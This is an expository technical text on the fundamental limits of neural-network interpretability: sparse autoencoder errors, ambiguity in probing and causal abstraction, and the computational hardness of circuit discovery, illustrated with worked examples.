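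Training compute grows faster than the dictionary. It is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and Templeton and colleagues expect the data to grow in proportion to the latents if each feature has to appear a fixed number of times. A dictionary a hundred times larger would then take 10,000 times as much compute to train. In the OpenAI runs, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n<sup>0.65</sup>, where n is the number of latents. That would lower the factor to about 2,000, although Gao and colleagues say that this trend must break eventually because each latent would have too few examples to learn from. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

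Storing activations also takes a lot of space. In the mid-sized model used as an example earlier, each layer produces 5,120 activations per token at 16 bits each. Saving them for 40 billion tokens would take about 410 terabytes for one layer and about 26 petabytes for all 64.

These requirements are high, but they come from searching ordinary text for features nobody has named. Someone who suspects that a model represents a particular coffee shop can write a thousand sentences about it and train a probe, even if the shop rarely appears in other text. Olah's dark matter is therefore mostly a problem for observers who don't know what they are looking for, including anyone checking a model for unexpected behaviour.

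### Predictable and unpredictable error

Rare features may account for little of the error, since they are seldom active. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used Olah's phrase "dark matter" for the error itself and examined what it consists of. They tried to predict each error from the activations with a linear map, using about 247,000 activation vectors and public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

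A linear map can predict the error from the activations when the error comes only from directions missing from the dictionary. If a layer has two activations and the dictionary contains only (1, 0), the error for (3, 4) is (0, 4) and the error for (1, 2) is (0, 2). Copying the second activation and setting the first to zero predicts both errors exactly. Errors from choosing the wrong latents usually can't be predicted this way.

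The best linear map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the autoencoder. A linear probe explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in their squared length. Shrinkage cannot fully explain why the errors were predictable. If it were the only cause, the errors would point in the same direction as the activations, but the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations.

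The predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes if the number of active latents was the same. It fell a little in some other layers. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error from one Gemma dictionary. The one for the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the predictable part, and its latents were harder to describe in words. These differences are small and come from a single dictionary, so they only hint that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features. The unpredictable part still affects the model's output, because adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions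 roughly in proportion to how much of the activations that part restored.

### What a one-step encoder misses

Some of the error comes from the encoder and would remain even with a perfect dictionary. The encoder takes one weighted sum per latent, whereas the sparse optimisation from the previous section solves for all the features together. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap, because the encoder amortises the search by learning one quick rule for all inputs instead of solving each input separately.

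The three directions at 120 degrees to each other are enough to prove that such a gap exists. Let each feature be 0 or 1, with at most two active, so that a search can always recover the pattern. Now consider what the encoder has to do for the first feature:

| Active features | Vector | Correct value of the first latent |
|---|---|---|
| f<sub>1</sub> | (1, 0) | 1 |
| f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 |
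| f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>3</sub> | (0.5, −0.87) | 1 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |

Since the ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, the weighted sum must be 1 in the first three rows and at most 0 in the last. The point (0.5, 0) lies halfway between the vectors in the second and third rows, so the sum must be 1 there as well. But this point also lies halfway between the vectors in the first and last rows, so the sum there can be at most 0.5. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions, so an observer with the right dictionary and this encoder would get wrong values for some inputs however long she trained the encoder.

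She could easily repair this failure. The first feature is active exactly when the first activation is above 0.25, so a threshold can identify the active latents and a short calculation can then find their values. Gao and colleagues tried the same repair on trained autoencoders. They kept the encoder's selection of active latents, recalculated the values, and got noticeably better reconstructions and predictions. When many features overlap, though, a single weighted sum may also select the wrong latents, and correcting that would require a fuller search.

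Engels and colleagues replaced the encoders of several Gemma dictionaries with gradient pursuit, a stronger search method that selects latents one at a time for each vector, and kept the number of active latents the same. This cut the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent and left its unpredictable part almost unchanged. The test may underestimate how much a better encoder could help, because gradient pursuit is greedy and can miss the best combination of latents. The dictionaries had also learned their directions together with the weak encoder, and training with a stronger one from the start might have produced better directions. Even so, most of the error in these autoencoders seems to come from something other than the encoder.

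### Curved features and the question of a floor

Another possible source is the assumption that each feature is a single direction. In earlier work, Engels and other colleagues found circular representations in language models, and Olah gives the example of a model that represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the days lie on a circle, an autoencoder can cover the circle with latents pointing in different directions and activate the nearest one.

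When the latents' directions are evenly spaced and only one latent is active at a time, 7 latents leave 6.4 per cent of the variance unexplained, 14 leave 1.7 per cent, and 28 leave 0.4 per cent. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter. The error falls more slowly for features with more dimensions, because covering a d-dimensional surface with n latents leaves an error roughly proportional to n<sup>−2/d</sup>. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes 32 times as many latents. The added latents all describe the same feature, so the larger dictionary doesn't cover any new ones.

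Four latents pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) could represent the whole circle exactly, if two of them were active at once. But the penalty on activity discourages this solution, because at 45 degrees the two values add up to 1.41, whereas a single latent pointing in that direction would need only 1. The poor scaling here follows from the kind of explanation that training rewards. It may be related to what Templeton and colleagues call feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Splitting can also reflect separate, more specific concepts, so an observer can't tell from the count alone whether she has found new features or more pieces of an old one.

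Slow improvement of this kind is hard to distinguish from an error floor. An error that falls as a very weak power of n looks flat over the range of sizes researchers can train, so a formula with a constant term will fit it well. Gao and colleagues did not expect to need a constant term, and they suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, which an autoencoder could reduce only extremely slowly. Understanding the network would not require interpreting that noise unless the network uses it. In the Gemma experiment, restoring the unpredictable error improved the model's predictions, which suggests that at least some of that error carries useful information.

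The evidence therefore shows a plateau for existing sparse autoencoders in the middle layers of a few models, at a fixed number of active latents, but it does not establish a minimum error for all sparse autoencoders. The constant in the OpenAI formula falls from 20 to 18 per cent when the number of active latents, k, rises from 32 to 128, and no theorem gives a minimum error that every sparse autoencoder must have on a trained language model. Such a theorem would apply to observers who describe activations as sums of a few fixed directions, but not to an observer who could use curves or several layers at once. Engels and colleagues found, for example, that autoencoder outputs from the preceding layer components could predict between 4 and 14 per cent of the unpredictable error. They concluded that there was room to improve autoencoders in ways other than making them larger.

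### Tests on random networks and random directions

A smaller reconstruction error matters little if the latents don't describe what the network has learned. To check this, researchers often ask a language model to write a description of each latent from examples, then test how well another model can use the description to recognise where the latent is active. In one version, the second model sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks correctly show where the latent is active. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

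Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to autoencoders for Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights were random. In the largest model, the latents' scores overlapped and the reconstruction measures were often similar, even though the random version had learned nothing about language. The scores differed more in the smallest models. They fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

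One possible explanation is that a random network still gives the same token a consistent starting vector, and much of that pattern survives the later layers. An autoencoder can find this pattern and produce a latent accurately described as "active on the word *bridge*". Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, which fits the idea that the network was building more abstract features. In the random models, they stayed simple. The autoencoders had therefore captured a difference between the trained and random models that the scores did not show.

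A more ordinary weakness of the scores is that an overly broad explanation can score well. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score, because the scoring method gave credit for correct cases with little penalty for false positives.

As a control on the autoencoder, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) restricted training so that the directions in the dictionary hardly moved from their random starting positions. According to Shi and colleagues, these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. If a dictionary can score well without learning its directions freely, a high score is poor evidence that it has found the directions the network uses.

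The restricted autoencoders may still have learned something. In a layer 5,120 activations wide, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.014. Turning one of them 10 degrees towards a feature raises its dot product with that feature to about 0.17, twelve times as much. A direction can therefore look almost unchanged and still respond far more strongly to one feature than a random direction typically would. The encoder may also learn. The control is stronger evidence against the evaluations than against the theory that features are directions.

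### Google DeepMind's change of course

Researchers can also judge an autoencoder by comparing it with a simpler tool on a practical task. After such a comparison, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The task was to recognise prompts with harmful intent, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes trained on the activations did better than probes restricted to a few of the autoencoder's latents. Later that year the team described a more pragmatic approach to interpretability, in which researchers choose a concrete safety goal, try the simplest method first and measure whether a more complicated one improves on it. The team still released a second public collection of autoencoders, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025.

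The result shows that a plain probe works better when the observer knows what she wants to detect and has labelled examples. It is weaker evidence about exploration, because a probe can't suggest a property that nobody has thought to test. A defender of autoencoders can point to a latent that Templeton and colleagues found when they looked through their dictionary. It was active on misspelled variable names in Python, and further tests showed that it also responded to bugs in C and Scheme, to division by zero and to invalid function inputs, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose.

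The researchers then changed the latent's value while the model was running. When they raised it on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they made it strongly negative on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug. This intervention showed that the model's behaviour depended on this direction, which a description-matching score could not have shown. An autoencoder trained on a random network could not pass the same test, because such a network has no competent behaviour to change. But each test takes work, and the researchers examined only a small selection of the roughly 12 million latents in use.

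## Several explanations that fit the same complete measurements

Two sparse autoencoders can reconstruct the same activations perfectly and still use different dictionaries. An observer who had both would still have to decide which dictionary, if either, describes the network, and she couldn't use reconstruction error to choose because it is zero for both. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data, up to harmless relabelling such as listing the latents in a different order. Measuring every activation exactly doesn't guarantee that, and a more flexible decoder can make the choice harder because it lets more explanations fit.

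### What an unlimited probe finds

Suppose a researcher wants to know where in a language model it becomes clear that a sentence is sarcastic. She trains a probe on each layer and compares the probes' accuracies. She will learn almost nothing from the comparison if she puts no limit on what the probes can compute.

Let Y be the property, X the input text and Z the activations of some layer. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Since the network computes Z from X alone, the data-processing inequality applies:

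I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X).

For example, let X be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let Y be whether X is odd. X carries one bit about Y. A layer that records only whether X is at least 2 carries no information about Y. A layer that stores 10X + 7 still carries one bit, which is the most any layer can carry about Y.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) applied this to language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The best possible probe on any layer can do no better than the best possible probe on the raw text. It will usually do no worse, since by Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem a layer's activations almost surely still determine the text. The same is true before training, when the network has learned nothing about language, because an unlimited probe can detect sarcasm without relying on anything the network has learned.

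### Usable information

Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that takes the observer's abilities into account, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start with a family V of decoders, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log<sub>2</sub>(probability given to the correct value) that any decoder in V can achieve when it reads X. H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that ignore X. The usable information is the difference:

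I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X).

If Y is a yes-or-no question with even odds, H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is 1 bit. A decoder in V that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 lowers this to 0.15 bits, so at least 0.85 bits are usable. When V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information.

Encrypted text shows how much the family matters. Suppose a sender encrypts each English message with a fresh 128-bit key, and the observer wants to know whether a message contains the word "Paris", which half of them do. By a classic estimate of Claude Shannon's, about 40 letters are enough to leave only one key that produces sensible English. A longer ciphertext therefore almost determines the message, but finding the key by trial would take up to 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. The usable information, in bits, is roughly:

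| What the decoder reads | Every function | Fast programs | Word search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ciphertext and key | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decrypted text | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Decryption adds no information in the first column, as the data-processing inequality requires, but it raises the usable information in the last column from 0 to 1. Processing can therefore create usable information, so the researcher can sensibly ask at which layer sarcasm becomes readable by a simple decoder. The answer may well differ between a trained network and an untrained one.

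The answer still depends on V. If two activations are independent random bits and Y is whether they differ, a linear decoder finds 0 bits about Y, while a decoder that can multiply the activations finds 1 bit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) review several attempts to choose V in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, and think the probing literature never resolved the question. Some researchers check how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, while others report a probe's accuracy against its complexity or measure the description length of the labels given the activations.

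### Matching a network to an algorithm

Many researchers hoped that interventions would settle questions that probes could not. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

To find that part, she needs an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. If the map is linear, it amounts to a rotation, and the variable occupies certain directions in the layer.

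One test task has four items and asks whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" are both true or both false. The algorithm stores the truth of each statement in a variable. For the input AABB, both variables are true, so it answers true. For ABCC, the first is false and the second is true. If the researcher copies the first variable from the ABCC run into the AABB run, the algorithm's answer for AABB changes to false. To make the same swap in the network, she converts the activations from both runs to new coordinates, copies the coordinates that correspond to the first variable, converts the result back and runs the remaining layers. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

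Sutter and colleagues prove that some alignment map gives a perfect score for any algorithm under five assumptions:

- *Countable inputs.* It is possible to list the inputs one after another, as with all finite texts.
- *No lost information.* Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- *Reachable outputs.* For every layer and every possible output, some activation vector makes the network choose that output.
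- *Enough room.* The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one more in every layer.
- *Correct answers.* The network solves the task.

Because of the last assumption, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that solves the network's task. This is still a serious problem, since the researcher wants to know which of these algorithms the network uses.

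A tiny network shows how a map can fit two algorithms at once. Its inputs are two bits, a and b. Its layer has two activations, of which the first is a + 2b and the second is always 0. It outputs 1 if the first activation is between 0.5 and 2.5 and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 1 exactly when a and b differ. Consider two algorithms with the same behaviour:

- *Copy.* Set v = a. Output 1 if v and b differ.
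- *Both.* Set v = 1 if a and b are both 1, and v = 0 otherwise. Output 1 if at least one input is 1 and v = 0.

For either algorithm, the map rewrites the activations as two coordinates, v and the original number a + 2b. When a swap changes v, the new pair of coordinates is one that no input produces. The map can therefore send it to any unused activation that makes the network give the required answer:

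| Input (a, b) | First activation | Output required after changing v in *Copy* | New activation | Output required after changing v in *Both* | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.1 |

Both algorithms score 100 per cent on the same network. The researcher has learned nothing about how the network works, because the map can use information about the input and the network to produce whichever answer the algorithm requires. The general proof relies on the same freedom in choosing the map. Uncountably many activation vectors lead to each output, while the possible swaps are countable, so the map can always send a swap to an unused vector that gives the required output.

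This is a fundamental limit for observers who accept any invertible map and require only agreement on these swaps. It gets worse as the class of maps grows. An observer with powerful tools can still choose a simple map, but she needs a reason to believe its answer over the others.

### Alignment with untrained networks

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map: one that left the neurons' activations unchanged, one that rotated them, and an invertible neural network.

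The network for the four-item task had three layers of 16 neurons and an accuracy above 99 per cent. With a rotation, the correct-looking algorithms scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. With the neural map, they scored close to perfect in all three layers, so the scores no longer pointed to a location. The neural map also scored above 80 per cent on a network with random weights. In practice, though, it didn't fit every algorithm. One that merely copies the first item stayed at around 50 per cent, probably because the map was too small.

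They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The prompts introduce two people, one of whom gives something to the other, as in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose one. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the neural map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, which could not do the task.

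The model with 410 million weights began to acquire the skill at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored almost 100 per cent from the start. Simpler neural maps succeeded only later in training, and the rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to find. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't turn it into a formal argument.

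The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task involves three equality tests p, q and r, and the correct answer is "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is logically the same as "q and (p or r)". They trained some networks to compute the first form and others to compute the second, and tried to align both forms with each:

| Form the network computes | Score of that form with a rotation | Score of the other form with a rotation | Result with the neural map |
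|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Perfect | About 75% | Almost no difference |
| q and (p or r) | Perfect | About 65% | Both perfect |

The rotation identified the right algorithm, but the neural map could not. This is evidence for linear maps, although the training method had made the test easier for them by putting the variables on separate neurons. If a network stored the variables along curves, a rotation might favour the wrong algorithm.

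### Counting circuits in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for rival explanations, using simple logical functions and networks small enough to list every candidate. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. They also found, as Sutter and colleagues report, that several algorithms could align with one network and that a single algorithm could align with different subspaces of it.

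A network with four neurons can again detect whether bits a and b differ. Neurons 1 and 3 both compute ReLU(a − b), neurons 2 and 4 both compute ReLU(b − a), and the network outputs 1 if their sum is above 0.5. Any circuit that keeps at least one neuron from each pair gives the right answers, so 3 × 3 = 9 of the 16 possible subsets of neurons work.

The final step can also be read in two ways, as outputting 1 if either kind of neuron is active or only if exactly one kind is. No input distinguishes these readings, because a − b and b − a are never both positive, so the total is 18 explanations.

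If the observer intervenes by setting neurons 1 and 2 to 1 at the same time, the network outputs 1. This rules out the "exactly one" reading and halves the number of possible explanations. The nine circuits remain, but they don't really contradict each other, because each is a correct claim about which neurons are sufficient. A full explanation would include all four neurons and the fact that one in each pair is a spare. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from asking for one small circuit in a network that contains duplicates.

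### Dictionaries without a natural set of units

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem for features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether the latents of a dictionary form a complete set of the smallest units. Adding some latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They then trained another autoencoder on the larger dictionary's directions, and it split many of the latents into simpler ones. For example, it split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger dictionary can therefore cover more while consisting of less basic units.

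This can happen even when the network has a tidy structure. Suppose a layer represents pictures of a single shape in a single colour, and each of the ten shapes and ten colours has its own direction, of length one and perpendicular to the others. A dictionary of 20 latents can rebuild every activation exactly, using two latents whose values add up to 2. So can a dictionary of 100 latents, one for each combination, using a single latent with a value of 1.41. The usual penalty on activity favours the second solution if the dictionary has enough latents for it.

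The researcher's choice of dictionary size therefore partly determines the answer. If she has never shown the network a purple hexagon, she can test the two dictionaries on one. The dictionary of 20 latents will describe it correctly, but the dictionary of 100 may have no latent for it. This would be evidence that the network treats colour and shape separately. The larger dictionary could still be useful, since someone who wants to detect red triangles may prefer a single latent for them.

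### When the data do single out directions

The feature directions are identifiable only under some conditions. In a layer with two activations and two features along perpendicular directions, the activations form a round cloud if the feature values are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so no method can recover the directions from it.

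Suppose instead that each feature is zero 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Both are non-zero on only 0.25 per cent of inputs, and exactly one is non-zero on 9.5 per cent. About 97 per cent of the non-zero activation vectors therefore lie on one of two lines, which are the feature directions. The observer still can't tell which feature to call the first, or whether a direction is long and its values small or the direction is short and its values large, but these ambiguities are harmless.

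Proofs of this kind become harder when features outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a guarantee that Chen and colleagues gave in 2025 for one variant of the sparse autoencoder, provided that the activations come from a particular statistical model. Cui and colleagues found in the same year that the best solutions of the autoencoders they analysed recover the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. Each result holds under its own assumptions. To apply the guarantee to a language model, a researcher has to show that the model's activations meet the conditions or that small violations have little effect on the result, and finding a latent that is easy to describe in words doesn't show either.

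An observer who can choose the inputs may do better. Liu proved in 2026 that she can recover the directions v<sub>i</sub> in a function of the form

σ<sub>1</sub>(v<sub>1</sub>·x) + σ<sub>2</sub>(v<sub>2</sub>·x) + …

from noisy readings of its output, if certain degenerate cases do not occur. There may be more directions than dimensions, and the response functions σ<sub>i</sub> may all be different. The role of choice is clearest when every σ<sub>i</sub> is a ReLU. The function then has a crease at right angles to each v<sub>i</sub>, and she can vary x until she crosses it. Autoencoders usually learn from activations that ordinary text happens to produce. Someone with the weights could also insert vectors of her own choosing into a layer, although the computation that follows may not have this simple form. Here a better experiment could remove the ambiguity.

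### Does Bell's theorem apply?

So far the problem has been that too many explanations fit. A stronger claim is that no decomposition into separate parts exists. In *Phase-Associative Memory*, Vishwakarma and Agostino (2026) argue that the difficulties of interpretability look structural rather than merely technical. They draw an analogy with Bell's theorem, which distinguishes properties that physicists haven't yet found from properties that have no definite value before measurement.

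In the usual version of Bell's test, one observer asks a particle question L or L′, and a distant observer asks a second particle question R or R′. Every answer is +1 or −1. Let E be the average product of the two answers, and let

S = E(L, R) + E(L, R′) + E(L′, R) − E(L′, R′).

Suppose each particle carries fixed answers to both of its questions. Each pair of particles then contributes L(R + R′) + L′(R − R′) to S, where the letters now stand for the answers. One bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so S must lie between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics allows values up to about 2.83, and experiments have found values above 2.

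Vishwakarma and Agostino cite studies that adapted this test to the interpretation of ambiguous language and reported absolute values of S between 2.0 and 2.6 for people and language models. They conclude that meaning is indeterminate until someone interprets it, and they think this explains why researchers have struggled to break networks into separable parts.

The conclusion about networks doesn't follow. In physics, the distance between the particles is supposed to prevent the answer on one side from depending on the question on the other, but a language model reads the whole prompt at once. An ordinary program that sees both questions can answer +1 every time, except when it gets L′ and R′ together, where it answers +1 and −1. Its score is 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4, which is above the quantum maximum, although every number inside the program has a definite value. A high S from a language model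 can therefore simply mean that its interpretation of one phrase depends on the rest of the prompt.

Vishwakarma and Agostino say that models built on ordinary real numbers may reproduce the effect, much as a conventional computer can simulate a quantum system. An observer of such a model can read any activation without disturbing it. The results are evidence against a dictionary that gives each word one fixed meaning regardless of context, but they don't rule out a decomposition whose features depend on context.

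The paper's experiment compares language models that compute with complex numbers to similar models that use real numbers, at five sizes from 5 million to 100 million parameters. The complex models had higher loss at every size, 5.56 against 4.78 for the smallest and 3.56 against 3.26 for the largest. Their loss fell faster with size, and the fitted lines cross at about 4.5 billion parameters. But the fit to perplexity puts the crossing at about 550 million. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the true curves would have to cross at the same size, and the mismatch shows that the extrapolation is unreliable. Even if the complex models clearly did better, that would show only that complex numbers suit language modelling, because the experiment doesn't test whether a network can be decomposed.

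The paper also cites problems with sparse autoencoders, including a claim that their reconstructions lose about 90 per cent of a frontier model's capability. The claim is based on a misreading of OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with a model trained on a tenth of its compute, since cutting compute by 90 per cent doesn't cut capability by the same proportion. Poor reconstructions from one kind of tool also don't rule out a better decomposition.

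### Ways to choose between explanations

One response to the ambiguity is to restrict the decoder. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the features linearly, and otherwise consider a trade-off between accuracy and complexity unavoidable. Even a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues proposed a less arbitrary restriction in 2022, which is to give the probe the same form as the component that reads the activations next. The probe then estimates what that component could extract, though the component may not actually extract it.

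Another is to require correct predictions in new situations. When Sutter and colleagues trained the neural map on one set of names and tested it on entirely new names, it no longer aligned the algorithm with an untrained Pythia model, whose earlier perfect score had depended on names the map had already seen. On the trained model, the neural map still scored 100 per cent and the rotation scored reasonably well. This is probably the best evidence that the dilemma is less severe in practice than in the theorem, which doesn't cover performance on new inputs. But it comes from one model and one task, and the tests on networks with a known algorithm didn't include a similar change of inputs.

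One weakness of interventions is that they can put a network into states that no input produces. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing a subspace can then affect the output through a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. Other researchers have replied that this may result from how one evaluates the intervention, and that it depends on what one means by a cause.

An observer can also accept several explanations, and often has no reason not to. The nine circuits in the tiny network are compatible, and the colour-and-shape dictionaries suit different purposes. But the "either" and "exactly one" readings imply different outputs if both kinds of neuron were active. If a later change to the network allowed both to be active, an auditor who had picked the wrong reading would predict the wrong output.

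## The computing cost of finding a circuit

An observer can test all 16 subsets of a four-neuron network. A network of 100 components has 2<sup>100</sup> subsets, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A computer a million times faster could test a network with only 20 more components in the same time. Even GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, has about 37,000 neurons.

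This observer has all the weights and can read every activation. Her question, for example which circuit is the smallest that reproduces a behaviour, has a definite answer. Finding it in a reasonable time depends on whether there is a method much faster than trying every subset of the network's components.

### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. Suppose an engineer wants to connect 100 towns with as little cable as possible. There are 10<sup>196</sup> ways to connect them without loops, far more than 2<sup>100</sup>, but she can find the best one by considering the 4,950 possible links from shortest to longest and laying each one unless it joins two towns that are already connected.

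Her method runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most proportional to a fixed power of the problem's size, n. Doubling n multiplies the number of steps by eight if a method takes n<sup>3</sup> steps, but squares it if the method takes 2<sup>n</sup>. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if a polynomial-time method exists for it.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it may be slow to find. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time method, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The hardness results below all depend on this conjecture or on similar ones.

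They are also worst-case results. A problem counts as hard if no fast method gets every instance right, even if most instances are easy.

### How hard the main questions are

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) applied this theory to interpretability in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. They were writing for cognitive scientists, some of whom hoped that full access to artificial networks would be a shortcut to theories of the mind. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed a longer list of questions in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Both papers concern multilayer perceptrons, which consist of plain layers of neurons and also form part of every transformer. A circuit here is a subset of the neurons together with the connections between them. The main questions are:

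- *Sufficient circuit.* Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network?
- *Necessary circuit.* Is there a set of at most k neurons that includes at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit? Removing such a set would break them all.
- *Ablation.* Is there a set of at most u neurons whose removal changes the network's output?
- *Patching.* Is there a set of at most k neurons that makes the network give the output for another input when the observer copies in their activations from that input?
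- *Robustness.* Does the output stay the same when the observer removes any k or fewer neurons from a given group?

An observer can ask each question about particular inputs or about every possible input.

| Question | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard |
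| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

For coNP problems, "no" answers are the ones that can be checked quickly. For example, an observer can show that a network is not robust by presenting just one set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

The class Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> contains problems of the form "is there a circuit whose output matches the model's on every input?" Computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in NP, because even checking a proposed circuit can be slow. Checking a circuit on one input takes a single run, but checking it on every combination of 100 yes-or-no values may take 2<sup>100</sup> runs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why some circuits match a model on the test prompts but fail on other text.

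Counting the sufficient circuits is also hard, so an observer has no quick general way to find out whether such circuits are common enough for a rough search to find one.

### Turning a social puzzle into a network

The proof for sufficient circuits uses a reduction, which turns every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. The known problem is clique, which is to determine whether a group of people includes k who all know each other.

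Suppose that A, B and C all know each other, D knows only C, and we want to know whether the group contains a trio who all know each other. The network for this group has ten neurons in four layers:

- One input neuron outputs 1.
- Four person neurons, one for each person, copy that 1.
- Four pair neurons, for AB, AC, BC and CD, each add up the outputs of their two people and subtract 1. A pair neuron therefore outputs 1 only if both people are in the circuit.
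- One output neuron adds up the pair neurons and subtracts 2. It outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise.

The full network outputs 1, because 4 − 2 is positive. A smaller circuit needs at least three active pair neurons to do the same. If it uses AB, AC and BC, it needs only three person neurons, for a total of eight neurons including the input and output. Any other three pairs involve all four people, so the circuit needs nine neurons. A sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons therefore exists exactly when the group contains a trio.

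The construction works for any group and any k, and building the network takes little time. A polynomial-time method for finding small circuits would therefore solve clique, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

Under the earlier definition of a fundamental limit, the set of systems here is all multilayer perceptrons, and the set of observers is all those that work in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method gives a wrong answer for some network. A more capable AI system would be subject to the same limit, because the theorem also covers any polynomial-time method it invents.

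### Small circuits and approximate answers

The problem may be hard only when the network is deep or the circuit is large. Parameterised complexity theory tests such ideas. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the slow part of the work depends only on some quantity k that is small in practice. With k = 10 and an input of size n = 1,000, a method that takes 2<sup>k</sup> × n steps needs about a million, while one that takes n<sup>k</sup> steps needs 10<sup>30</sup>. Computer scientists believe that W[1]-hard problems have no method of the faster kind.

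The Clique problem is W[1]-hard in the clique size k. The reduction always produces a network with four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. Finding a sufficient circuit therefore stays hard even when all these quantities are small at once. A network of 1,000 neurons has 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> candidate circuits of ten neurons, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 8 million years. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problems about necessary circuits, ablation and patching also stay hard for shallow networks and small sets of neurons.

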